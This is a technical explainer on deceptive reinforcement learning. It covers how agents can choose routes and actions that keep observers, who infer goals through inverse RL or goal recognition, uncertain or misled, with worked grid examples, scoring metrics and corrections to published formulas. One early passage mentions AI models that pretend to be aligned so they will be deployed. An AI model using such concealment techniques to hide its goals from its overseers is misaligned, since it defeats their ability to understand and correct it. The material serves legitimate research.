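# Deceptive reinforcement learning: hiding a reward function from observers who infer it from behaviour

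## Why visible behaviour reveals a reward function, and what hiding it means

Deceptive reinforcement learning is the study of agents that pursue a goal in view of observers without letting them work out what it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function specifies how much reward each outcome gives. The reward function therefore encodes what the agent's owner cares about. Anyone who watches the agent for long enough can try to infer the reward function from its actions, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms automate that inference. Researchers in deceptive reinforcement learning look for behaviour that still collects most of the reward but makes the inference fail.

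Forest rangers are a standard example, and *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses them to motivate its work. A sensible patrol goes most often to where the animals are, so a poacher who records the patrols learns where to hunt. The rangers cannot patrol invisibly, and a patrol that ignored the animals would be useless. They need routes that both monitor the animals and mislead the poacher. Police patrols and cash trucks pose the same problem, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) opens with the cash truck example. These examples motivate the research but are not field evidence. The experiments run mostly in small simulated worlds.

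In all of this work, a designer writes the concealment into the agent's objective. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), contrasts this with deception that emerges in training without anyone designing it. For example, a model may acquire goals its developers did not intend and pretend to be aligned so that they will deploy it.

### The basic terms on a grid of nine squares

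A ranger starts in the middle of the bottom row of a reserve three squares wide and three squares high, and can move one square at a time north, south, east or west. Animals gather at a waterhole in the north-west corner. A second waterhole, in the north-east corner, is dry this year. Poachers know about both waterholes but not which one has water. The ranger gets a reward of 10 for reaching the north-west corner, which ends the trip, and no reward for anything else.

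This is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (the nine squares), actions (the four moves), transition probabilities (the chance that an action in one state leads to another state, here always one or zero), a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later reward worth less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third move is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 at the start.

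A policy is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A Q-value is the expected future reward of taking a particular action in a particular state and acting well afterwards. At the start, north and west each have a Q-value of 8.1, because both lie on a shortest route of three moves. East has a Q-value of 6.56, because the best route after it takes five moves in all. If the water were in the north-east corner, the values of east and west would swap and north would still be worth 8.1. A poacher can therefore learn something about where the water is from a first move west, but not from a first move north.

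The occupancy measure records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For a ranger who goes north, north, west, it is 1 for "north from the start", 0.9 for "north from the centre", 0.81 for "west from the top middle", and zero for everything else. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that move and summing the results gives 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which is again the expected reward. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) explains that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. Dividing the entry for an action by the total for its state gives the probability of that action, at least in the states the agent visits. An observer who records enough trips can estimate the occupancy measure by counting.

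### What an observer can recover

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first formal treatment of IRL in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. One of the simpler methods, apprenticeship learning, shows how this can work. The observer describes each state and action by a list of features (which square it is, for example) and averages those features over the recorded trips. Starting from an arbitrary policy, the observer then

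1. compares that policy's feature averages with the recorded ones,
2. sets a reward that favours the features on which the recorded agent scores higher,
3. computes the best policy for that reward, and repeats until the averages nearly match.

Kim and colleagues point out that this method and the two others they test depend on the same averages from the recorded trips. The occupancy measure determines those averages, so they have the deceptive agent manipulate that measure.

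IRL never identifies a unique reward. If the north-west corner gave a reward of 20 instead of 10, the ranger would walk the same route. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, for which every policy is optimal. Now suppose the ranger gained 4.5 for entering the centre square and lost 5 for leaving it. After discounting, the two amounts cancel exactly, so no route becomes better or worse. This is an instance of potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state (zero where the trip ends) and replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the ambiguity remains even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

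The observer can never be sure of the reward, but that uncertainty gives the agent little protection. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which changes to a reward an observer cannot detect. If the agent is optimal and sometimes takes each of its equally good actions, these are the changes that leave the optimal actions in every state the same. (An agent that makes random errors, but fewer of them when they lose more reward, reveals more than this, because its error rates depend on how much reward is at stake.) So the rewards that the observer cannot tell apart all lead to the same optimal behaviour in that environment. A poacher doesn't need to know whether the reward in the corner is 10 or 20, or whether the centre square carries a shaping term, because the ranger's best policy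 leads to the north-west waterhole in every case.

Observers can also rule out the all-zero reward, which would explain any behaviour, by preferring rewards that single out the behaviour they observed. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested such an attack on 24 small grid worlds. Their algorithm looked for a reward under which the agent's policy beat the alternatives by a large margin, and broke ties by choosing the smallest such reward. Although they call the problem of inferring the reward under-constrained, they found that policies trained with privacy-protecting noise failed to protect it.

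Ambiguity does matter when the observer wants to use the inferred reward in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, where the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can take essentially any value. The proof assumes that rewards may depend on the state an action leads to. This ambiguity would hamper a poacher who wanted to predict patrols after a flood changed how rangers can move, but it doesn't help rangers whose reserve stays the same.

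A more promising weakness is the assumption that links behaviour to reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that every IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, and that most use some form of noisy optimality, in which the agent does what is best for it, with some errors. They cite experiments in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and in which the errors shrank as the model improved. The observer cannot easily learn the right model from the same recordings, because earlier theorems they review show that learning the model and the reward together, with a preference for simple explanations, always admits degenerate solutions. A deceptive agent deliberately makes the standard model false. This seems to be the main opportunity for concealment, but it also suggests where concealment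 is fragile, since an observer who stops assuming honesty has a better model.

### Hiding the truth and showing something false

The military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley defined deception as "the distortion of perceived reality". They held that the only two ways to deceive are dissimulation, which hides the truth, and simulation, which shows something false. They described three variations of each and thought that a deceptive strategy typically combines several. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) brought their theory and its vocabulary into reinforcement learning.

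On the grid, a ranger dissimulates by going north, north, west. The first two moves are equally good for either waterhole, so the poachers learn nothing from them. The route loses no value, because it is one of the three shortest. A ranger who simulates goes east, north, north to the dry waterhole, exactly as someone heading for the north-east corner would, and then turns west. The detour makes the trip five moves long and cuts its value from 8.1 to 6.56, a loss of 19 per cent.

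Kim and colleagues argue that uncertainty may not be enough to stop an adversary, which is a reason to use simulation even though dissimulation can sacrifice no reward. Someone who watches a self-driving car may still predict when its owner is away from home, even if the exact departure and return times are uncertain. Simulation can create a false belief that sends the adversary to the wrong place, rather than leaving the right place among the possibilities.

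### Putting the observer's belief into the reward

To compute a deceptive policy, the designer has to specify how much the agent values each belief the observer might hold. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, do this with a belief-induced reward, L(s, B, a), which depends on the state s, the observer's current belief B and the agent's action a. The agent then plans over state-belief pairs, so an action can be worthwhile because of the state it leads to or because of how it changes the observer's belief. If the belief changes only in response to the latest state and action, the problem is still an ordinary MDP that standard methods can solve.

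The running example has robbers on a grid with three banks and police who want to know which bank is the target. For every time step at the target, the robbers receive 10 if the police's current guess is wrong and lose 10 if it is right. At each step, the police keep their guess with probability 0.9, and otherwise switch to one of the banks that the robbers' last move reached or brought them closer to. Robbers who ignore the police walk straight to the target and stay there, and in the long run they lose 10 per step. The optimal deceptive policy earns about 3.9 per step by staying at the target until the police guess correctly, walking towards another bank until the police believe that one is the target, and then returning.

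Forbidding the robbers to enter one of the two false targets made no noticeable difference to their earnings. Forbidding both cut their earnings sharply, since the robbers then found it harder to make a false target look convincing. These police are weak because they have no memory, so the same trick works on them indefinitely.

To use the method, the agent must also know what the observer currently believes, how that belief changes, and how it affects the payoff. Ornik and Topcu tested what happens when each kind of knowledge is incomplete. Robbers who knew only a range for the speed of police learning, or for the size of the prize, still earned about 3.5 per step. Robbers who could not observe the police's belief did clearly worse, though still far better than robbers who ignored the police. The method is also computationally demanding. In a second example, where the belief concerns the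 agent's own position on a grid of 25 squares, the joint problem already has 625 states.

When the secret is the reward function itself, researchers use a version of this set-up called the deceptive MDP. It adds three things to an ordinary MDP: a candidate set containing the true reward and at least one decoy, a set of beliefs that the observer might hold about which candidate is true, and a belief-induced reward L. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of L. The definition leaves L open, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a designer would typically choose a weighted sum:

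L = (1 − ω) × reward + ω × deception

Here the deception term is some measure of how badly the observer is doing, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much that matters. (Some later papers attach ω to the reward term instead, so that a larger ω means less deception.)

Choosing ω is hard because the two terms come in different units. Suppose the deception term gives 1 for every move that leaves the poachers thinking the waterholes are equally likely, and 0 for a move that reveals the ranger's destination. From the top middle square, the ranger can step west and collect (1 − ω) × 10, or walk up and down the middle column for ever, which is worth ω × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = ω × 10. The ranger goes straight to the waterhole if ω is below 0.5 and never arrives if it is above 0.5. If the same reward is expressed in units a tenth of the size, the waterhole is worth 100 and the switch comes at about 0.91,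 even though the ranger's preferences among routes have not changed.

Liu and colleagues observe that putting both terms on a common scale is not enough, because dissimulation can be subtle and the deception measure has to register small differences between honest and deceptive behaviour. Their deeper objection is that a policy that maximises L is optimal only if the agent's model of the observer is correct, which they consider unlikely. Chirra and colleagues set a minimum amount of true reward that the policy must earn, rather than picking a weight by hand.

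### One journey or many

"Hiding a reward function" can refer to two different problems. In one, the observer has a short list of candidate rewards, such as two waterholes or three banks, and watches a single journey to work out which is the right one before the journey ends. The agent succeeds if the observer stays wrong or undecided until late in the journey. Liu and colleagues work on this problem, and they justify the short list by arguing that an adversary usually has some idea of an actor's likely goals.

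In the other problem, the observer records many journeys and uses them to reconstruct a reward, initially treating every reward function as possible. IRL addresses this problem, and the poachers face it if they know nothing about the reserve beforehand. The agent succeeds if the reconstructed reward is a poor guide to the true one, however many journeys the observer used. Some cases fall between the two problems. In Cao and colleagues' version of the cash-truck problem, the observer chooses among possible destinations, but does so over many journeys and learns after each one where the truck really went.

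A method that hides the destination of a single journey may not work over repeated journeys. Chirra and colleagues point out that such methods assume the trip stops at the goal, so an observer who sees several complete trips can look at where they end. The route north, north, west leaves the poachers unsure of the destination for two of its three moves, but every recording of it ends at the same waterhole.

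## The naive observer of a single journey, and how its errors are scored

After every move, an observer of a single journey has to judge how likely each candidate reward is. Researchers need an exact model of this observer so that a deceptive agent can predict what a move will reveal and an experimenter can score how well the agent hid its goal. The usual model is naive, meaning it assumes that the agent may make mistakes but isn't trying to hide its goal.

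### From wasted reward to a probability

The basic idea comes from plan recognition, the study of how to infer plans from actions. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compared the cost of reaching a goal by way of the observed actions with the cost of reaching it without them. The smaller the extra cost, the likelier the goal. Liu and colleagues adapted this to reinforcement learning by comparing Q-values. For each candidate reward r, their observer computes a Q-difference:

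Δ(r) = Σ [Q_r(s, a) − max Q_r(s, a′)]

The sum runs over the observed moves, and the maximum over all the actions a′ available in that state. Each term is the expected reward that the agent gave up, if r was its true reward, by not taking the best action. Behaviour that is optimal for r gives a Q-difference of zero, and every wasteful move makes it more negative. The observer then weighs each candidate by its prior probability and the exponential of its Q-difference:

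P(r | moves) = P(r) × exp(Δ(r)) / Σ P(r′) × exp(Δ(r′))

Suppose the ranger's first move is west. The Q-difference is 0 for the north-west waterhole and 6.56 − 8.1 = −1.54 for the north-east one. If the poachers started out undecided, they now give the north-west waterhole a probability of 82 per cent and the north-east one 18 per cent. A first move north would have left them at 50:50.

Liu and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, print a slightly different formula that multiplies by the prior after the division, so the results don't add up to one. With two candidates that fit equally well and priors of 0.9 and 0.1, this formula gives 0.45 and 0.05. Anyone who implements it should renormalise, which restores 0.9 and 0.1. With equal priors the error does little harm, because it shrinks every probability by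 the same factor and doesn't change which action leaves the observer most uncertain.

The sum becomes much simpler if every move costs 1 under all candidates and there is no discounting. Each term then depends only on whether the move brought the agent closer to the candidate goal, and the terms add up to

Δ(r) = distance from start to goal − distance from current position to goal − moves so far

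The number of moves so far is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the observer normalises, and the observer needs to know only where the agent started and where it is now. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) proves a similar result for Ramírez and Geffner's rule: in nearly all cases, the start and the current location are enough to rank the goals correctly. An observer can therefore compute a map of the most likely goal at every location before the agent appears.

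The naive observer can't tell a ranger who walks to the dry waterhole, doesn't stop, and turns back to the middle of the top row from one who came straight up the middle. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), by the same two authors, points out that a person would react differently, since passing through a possible destination without stopping immediately shows that it isn't the real one.

### Reward scale sets the observer's confidence

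If three candidates have equal priors and Q-differences of 0, −1 and −2, the exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Shannon entropy, −Σ P × log₂ P, measures the observer's uncertainty. Here it is 1.20 bits, compared with a maximum of 1.58 when all three candidates are equally likely.

Doubling all the rewards gives no agent a reason to behave differently, but it changes the Q-differences to 0, −2 and −4, the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy to 0.64 bits. The observer becomes much more confident on the same evidence.

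The effect can be large with the rewards researchers use. Liu and colleagues gave their agents 10,000 for reaching the goal, and Lewis and Miller gave theirs 100. Both deducted 1 for an ordinary move. With Lewis and Miller's discount factor of 0.99, a step that lengthens a trip from ten moves to twelve lowers the Q-difference by about 3.6 if the goal is worth 100, which multiplies the odds against that goal by 37. If the goal is worth 10,000, the step lowers the Q-difference by about 184, which almost rules the goal out. Without discounting, the step would lower the Q-difference by 2 in either case.

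A common remedy is to multiply the Q-difference by a rationality coefficient β, which explicitly sets the observer's confidence. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling the rewards, so nobody can estimate β from choices alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the estimate requires a calibration reward function.

In simulations of people giving feedback to a robot, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β hurt the inference more than underestimating it. The paper also proves that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A deceptive detour is a deliberate suboptimal choice, so a naive observer who assumes a high β should be easier to mislead. The designer's choice of reward scale also affects how easily the observer is misled.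 When the ranger first steps east, away from the water, the poachers give the true waterhole a probability of 18 per cent, but with the rewards doubled, they give it only 4 per cent.

### What the Q-difference leaves out

The exponentials make the rule look like the standard model of a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ). *Human irrationality* (2021) calls this the most popular stochastic model in reward inference, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still uses it. But the two are not quite the same. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is

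P(a | s, r) = exp(βQ_r(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ_r(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions available. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) writes out the inference in this form. The Q-difference rule compares the chosen action only with the best one, so it ignores how many other actions would have been nearly as good.

Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0 under candidate A, and both are worth 1 under candidate B. The agent takes the first action, which is optimal under both candidates, so both Q-differences are zero and the observer stays at 50:50. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 expects an agent pursuing A to take this action 73 per cent of the time, and an agent pursuing B to take it half the time, so its probabilities become 59:41 in favour of A. Raising β widens the gap towards 67:33, because an agent pursuing A would then take the first action almost every time. An agent that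 plans against the Q-difference rule would therefore treat the first action as perfectly ambiguous, even though a Boltzmann observer would count it as evidence for A.

Ramírez and Geffner saw a version of this problem. In one of their examples, the agent can move only horizontally or vertically, and its first move is up. All three possible goals lie above it, but only one is directly above. The move is on a shortest route to each goal, but it is more likely if the agent is heading for the one directly above, because an agent going to either of the others could just as well have started sideways. Their own rule accounts for this by comparing the best plan that includes the observed moves with the best plan that doesn't.

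Masters and Sardina reproduced the example and found that the correction was tiny. The full rule gave the goal straight ahead a probability of 0.342 and the others 0.329 each, while a simpler rule gave all three 0.333. This case never arose in their randomly generated problems. They also showed that the full rule stops making the distinction once a goal has more than one shortest route. It gave equal probabilities to a goal with two shortest routes and a goal with 3,003, although an agent heading for the latter had far more ways to avoid the observed path.

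Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, use an observer that does take the alternatives into account. It has three ingredients: prior beliefs about the goals, a cost for each move, and an efficiency parameter α. For each goal, the observer expects a policy that keeps costs low but also keeps some randomness, with α setting how much the randomness counts. This is the principle of maximum entropy, which also underlies a method for inferring rewards from many journeys, maximum causal entropy IRL. The expected policy takes each action with probability exp((Q − V) / α), where V is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values that rises when several actions are good. The belief is then approximately

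P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × exp(V at current position − V at start)

with V measured in units of α. Like the simplified Q-difference rule, it depends only on the start and the current position. The approximation holds when chance has little effect on how the agent moves.

As α approaches zero, the observer expects perfect efficiency. As α grows, the observer comes to expect aimless wandering, so it learns nothing from any path and cannot be misled. Savas and colleagues varied α in a small grid world where each move cost 10. When α was 1 or less, the agent could deceive the observer just by leaving the squares that a perfectly efficient traveller would use. At higher values it had to go closer to the decoy. At α = 20 and above, it took a shortest route to its goal. The parameter has the same problem of scale as β, since dividing all the costs by α gives an identical observer.

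### Scores for one journey

The most direct score is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal. Liu and colleagues recorded it at nine checkpoints, one after every tenth of the path. Entropy measures dissimulation, because it is highest when the observer considers all the candidate goals equally likely. *Deceptive Path-Planning* omits the minus sign from the entropy formula, so lower values in that paper mean more ambiguity. The simulation value is the probability of the most likely decoy minus that of the true goal, and researchers usually average it over the path. A positive value means that the observer favours a decoy.

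Entropy alone cannot distinguish an observer leaning towards the truth from one leaning towards a decoy, but the simulation value can. If the observer assigns probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to three candidates, the entropy is 1.20 bits whichever candidate is true. The simulation value is −0.42 if the first candidate is true and +0.58 if the third is.

Other scores concern timing. *Deceptive Path-Planning* calls a step truthful if the true goal is more likely than every other candidate, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive step. Experimenters often count the steps after it, when a rational observer knows where the agent is going and can still act. Another score, deceptive density, is one divided by the total number of truthful steps.

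Path cost shows what the concealment costs. It is usually the length of the agent's path divided by that of the shortest path.

The table gives scores for three trips to the north-west waterhole. The scores use the Q-difference rule, with a reward of −1 per move and no discounting, and are averages over every square the ranger enters, including the last.

| Route | Path cost | Probability of true goal | Entropy (bits) | Simulation value | Moves after last deceptive point |
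|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, north, north | 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 | −0.76 | 3 |
| North, north, west | 1 | 0.63 | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1 |
| East, north, north, west, west | 1.67 | 0.35 | 0.62 | +0.30 | 1 |

The middle route is the most deceptive by entropy, and the detour past the dry waterhole is the most deceptive by simulation value. Both routes have the same last deceptive point, the middle of the top row. Reporting only one of these scores therefore implicitly chooses which kind of deception counts.

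### How the scores mislead

An agent that never reaches its goal can appear highly deceptive. A ranger who walks up and down the middle column forever keeps the poachers at 50:50 and the entropy at its maximum, and never passes a last deceptive point. Lewis and Miller met this problem when they tested a version of Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model, which chooses actions that keep the candidates about equally likely. In a world with continuous movement, it appeared to be the most deceptive agent towards the end of its paths, but the result was distorted by runs that never reached the goal, because the true goal stayed improbable in them. Path cost is only a rough indicator of such failures, because the experimenter has to cut off an endless run somewhere and the average depends on where. Reporting how often the agent arrives and scoring only the completed journeys would be clearer.

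Checkpoints at fixed percentages of a journey also hide differences in path length. In Lewis and Miller's tests, the same ambiguity agent took paths about 1.6 times as long as the shortest, against 1.1 times for the method they proposed. If the shortest path has 50 moves, the last fifth of the journey is 16 moves for the ambiguity agent and 11 for the proposed method. If both reveal their goal at the 80 per cent mark, their curves look identical, but the ambiguity agent makes five more moves after revealing it. The ambiguity agent did significantly worse when scored by the number of steps after the last deceptive point, which takes this difference into account.

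*Deceptive Path-Planning* measures the position of the last deceptive point by path completion, which is the shortest distance from the start to the goal minus the shortest distance from the current position to the goal. Circling a decoy therefore adds steps without adding to path completion. The paper motivates this measure by comparing a path that stays deceptive until step 312 and then has 200 steps to go with one that stays deceptive until step 203 and then has 10 to go. The first deceives for longer, but the second gets much closer to its goal before the deception ends.

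The map also limits what any agent can achieve. Near the true goal, every position makes that goal the likeliest. *Deceptive Path-Planning* gives a lower bound for the radius of this zone. For each decoy, the bound is

(distance from true goal to decoy + distance from start to true goal − distance from start to decoy) / 2

and the smallest value over all the decoys applies. On the ranger's grid this is (2 + 3 − 3) / 2 = 1, so no route can do better than the single exposed move of the second and third trips in the table. A poor score may mean only that the decoys are in the wrong places. A good score may mean little too, because honest agents are often ambiguous by accident. On 50 problems set on video-game maps, 78 per cent of ordinary shortest paths were still deceptive a tenth of the way to the zone, and 12 per cent were deceptive just before they reached it. Scores from different maps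 are hard to compare unless an honest agent has travelled the same maps.

Even near-identical observers can assign different probabilities to the same behaviour. Masters and Sardina's location-only rule ranks the goals in the same order as the rule it simplifies, but on wasteful paths through maps of connected rooms, its probabilities matched the original rule's exactly in only 24 to 37 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, the average gap was as large as 0.34 in some conditions. In the ranger's grid with β = 1, when the ranger arrives at the north-west waterhole, a version that counts the whole route gives that waterhole a probability of 0.81, while the location-only version gives it 0.57. Two papers could therefore report very different probabilities for the same behaviour.

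Liu and colleagues scored their agent with a cost-based recogniser of this kind, rather than the Q-difference rule it plans with, to keep some separation between the method and its evaluation. This is better than scoring an agent with the observer it was built to fool. But the two rules are similar and both assume the agent is honest, so a good score is little evidence that the agent would deceive an observer who makes different assumptions.

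A change in the observer's belief matters only if it changes what the observer does. Lewis and Miller ran a pursuit game in which a pirate heads for whichever goal currently looks most likely and tries to capture the agent there. Some detours lowered the probability of the true goal, but it remained the most likely one, so the pirate kept to the same course and the agent wasted its time. Other detours made the pirate believe the agent was heading for a decoy, but the decoy lay on the way to the true goal.

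## Choosing ambiguous or irrational-looking actions

Liu and colleagues built two agents that decide at each move how much to reveal. The ambiguity model chooses moves that leave a naive observer as uncertain as possible. The irrationality model favours moves that make little sense under any of the candidate rewards.

Both models use a separate Q-function for each candidate, which the designer computes in advance as if the agent would pursue that candidate honestly. The agent introduces deception only when it chooses actions, so a designer can make it more or less deceptive without retraining it. But the agent looks only one move ahead. Its Q-values assume that it will behave optimally from the next move on, which a deceptive agent often won't. For the path-planning tests, Liu and colleagues computed the Q-functions by value iteration, which requires a complete model of the environment. The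 ambiguity model does much worse when the agent has to learn the Q-functions by trial and error.

### How the ambiguity model chooses

Before every move, the agent

1. discards the actions that make no progress towards the true reward,
2. works out, for each remaining action, which decoys that action would still make sense for,
3. predicts the probabilities that a naive observer would give to the true reward and those decoys after seeing the action, and
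4. takes the action that leaves those probabilities with the highest entropy.

Suppose there are three candidate reward functions and three possible actions, and the agent's actions so far were all optimal for every candidate. The table shows the Q-differences after each action, with the true reward first, and what the observer would conclude if every decoy stayed in the calculation.

| Action | Q-differences | Observer's probabilities | Entropy (bits) |
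|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, −1, −2 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.20 |
| B | −0.5, −0.5, −2 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1.37 |
| C | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 |

An honest agent would choose action A. Action C falls short of the best action by the same amount under every candidate reward function, so the observer learns nothing from it, and it leaves the observer's beliefs about the candidates with the highest entropy.

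The agent can take C only if C passes the progress filter, which compares an action's Q-value under the true reward with that of the previous action. Suppose the previous action was worth 8. If A is now worth 8.9 and B and C are each worth 8.4, all three pass and the agent takes C. If A is worth only 8.3, B and C are worth 7.8 and fail, so the agent has to take A, even though it is the most revealing of the three. B and C always pass or fail together because both are worth 0.5 less than A.

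The filter gets the agent to its goal. On the ranger's grid, with γ = 0.9, the ambiguity model sends the ranger north twice, because moving north keeps the poachers' beliefs at 50:50. From the top middle square, going back south would also keep them at 50:50, so without the filter the ranger would walk up and down the middle column forever. But that move is worth 8.1, less than the previous move's 9, so the filter rejects it. It rejects east for the same reason, which leaves only west, to the waterhole.

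In a deterministic environment, accepting only actions that strictly increase the Q-value guarantees that the agent reaches the goal. The agent can never repeat the same action in the same state, so it eventually has nowhere left to go but the goal. Lewis and Miller require this strict increase, whereas Liu and colleagues also accept actions that leave the Q-value unchanged, which would let the ranger walk into a fence indefinitely.

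If the agent can move only north, south, east and west, with all moves weighted equally, the strict filter keeps it on a shortest route even when it acts ambiguously, because every permitted move brings it one step closer to the goal. The experiments also allowed diagonal moves, which can bring the agent closer to the goal while wasting part of the distance covered, so ambiguity can make the path longer.

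Lewis and Miller argue that this kind of ambiguity works whatever recognition system the observer uses, because actions that move equally towards two rewards make those rewards indistinguishable. This claim is too strong, since a Boltzmann observer can learn something from an action that the Q-difference rule treats as perfectly ambiguous. The ambiguity model predicts beliefs with that rule, so it doesn't account for what such an observer learns. The argument still has some merit, because a route that serves two destinations equally well tells most observers little about which one is the goal, whereas a detour designed to exploit one observer's formula may not deceive an observer who uses a different one.

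### Pruning decoys that no longer make sense

Liu and colleagues give the example of an escort driver in Paris with three possible destinations. The driver first takes a road that makes some progress towards all three, then makes a turn that almost rules out one of them. Trying to keep that destination plausible would then only lengthen the trip, so it makes more sense to stay ambiguous between the other two.

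The model does this by pruning, which applies the same progress test to each decoy. If an action's gain under a decoy is below a threshold, δ, the model leaves that decoy out of the entropy calculation for that action. With δ = 0, it leaves out every decoy that the action moves away from. A negative δ keeps decoys in despite small moves away from them, and δ = −∞ turns pruning off.

Pruning mainly prevents zigzagging. An agent that never prunes tries to keep all the candidates equally likely. A step to the left makes the left-hand decoy look likelier, so the most ambiguous next step may be to the right, and the one after that to the left again. The progress filter can allow this, since each diagonal step still brings the agent closer to its goal. Diagonal moves have length √2 in the experiments, so a journey north made of alternating north-west and north-east steps is 41 per cent longer than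 a straight one. In an example map from Liu and colleagues, the agent without pruning zigzags repeatedly, while the agent with pruning prunes one decoy at each of three turns and takes a shorter path.

Pruning also changes how actions compare. If action A in the table moved away from the second decoy, the agent would calculate entropy over two candidates instead of three, and A's entropy would fall from 1.20 to 0.84 bits. The agent therefore has a reason not to abandon a decoy while it has an alternative. But if every available action moves away from all the decoys, every entropy is zero and the rule can't rank the actions. Liu and colleagues suggest setting a minimum number of candidates to keep.

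The idea resembles a shortcut for observers in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017). To avoid spending time on unlikely goals, their goal-recognition program drops a goal when the angle between the agent's latest movement and the planned route to that goal exceeds a threshold, which they set at 120 degrees. They based this rule on studies in which people expected movement to continue in a straight line and discounted goals that an agent was moving away from or past. The program never reconsiders a dropped goal, so one mistake can eliminate the right answer. A deceptive agent doesn't have to rule goals out permanently, and the ambiguity model reconsiders every decoy at each step.

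The observer in the Q-difference rule never drops a candidate, though. A decoy that the agent has pruned may still look likely to that observer, in which case the agent misses a chance to exploit it. Pruning therefore shortens the path but makes the agent's behaviour somewhat less ambiguous to this observer.

Lewis and Miller use the symbol δ differently, so its values can't be carried over from one paper to the other. Their δ is the threshold for the progress filter, so it determines which actions the agent may take, not which decoys it considers. With a loose threshold, their agents drifted between the candidate goals and never reached the true one, so Lewis and Miller settled on δ = 0.

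### Two errors in the printed formulas

Anyone who implements the ambiguity model from the 2021 formulas will get an agent that misbehaves. The rule for choosing an action reads

arg min −κ Σ P × log₂ P

where κ is a normalising term. The expression after "arg min" is the entropy, so the formula selects the most revealing action. The accompanying text describes the opposite, an agent that maximises entropy. Followed literally, the formula would send the ranger west on the first move. Lewis and Miller restate the rule with "arg max", which matches the text.

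The other error is in the measure of progress, which Liu and colleagues call the Q-gain. Written out in full, it is

G(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a′) + Q(s₀, a₀)

where (s′, a′) is the previous state and action and (s₀, a₀) is the first. The text describes a negative gain as a move away from the reward, and the first two terms express exactly that. The third term is the value of the first move of the journey. It stays the same throughout and is often large, so it can make bad moves look like progress. When the ranger considers going south from the top middle square, the first two terms give 8.1 − 9 = −0.9, but the full formula gives +7.2. The move passes the filter, wins on entropy, and starts an endless walk up and down the column.

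Lewis and Miller print the same extra third term, yet report that their agents reliably reach the goal with a threshold of zero. The code for both papers probably left that term out of the comparison. An implementer should leave it out too and check that the agent reaches the goal.

### Behaviour that suits no candidate

In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) ask when an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can call its behaviour irrational. They imagine a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is useless for eggs but sensible for boiled potatoes, so the observer can't call it irrational. Heating the oven is irrational because it is irrelevant to all three dishes. Taking out a frying pan, then peeling potatoes, then opening a can of soup is also irrational, because each action suits one dish but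 the sequence wastes effort whichever dish the cook is making.

They measure this by dividing the cost of the best plan for each goal by the cost of the best plan that includes everything the agent has already done, then taking the highest ratio over all the goals. By this measure, an agent heading for a decoy is rational until it turns away. A ranger walking to the dry waterhole scores 1 throughout the trip, because the ranger is following a best route to that corner. When the ranger turns back to the top middle square, the score falls to 0.6, since reaching either corner by that route takes five moves instead of three.

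Liu and colleagues turned the measure into a rule for choosing actions:

score = (1 − α) × Q′ + α × (1 − max Δ)

Q′ is the action's Q-value under the true reward, rescaled so that the best available action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The last bracket measures irrationality using the highest Q-difference Δ among the candidates. Δ is calculated over the whole path so far because an action may look sensible until it is considered with the earlier ones. The agent is honest when α = 0 and becomes less rational as α increases. On an example map, agents with α = 0.15 and α = 0.3 first moved away from both possible destinations, and the agent with α = 0.3 lingered in a corner before setting off.

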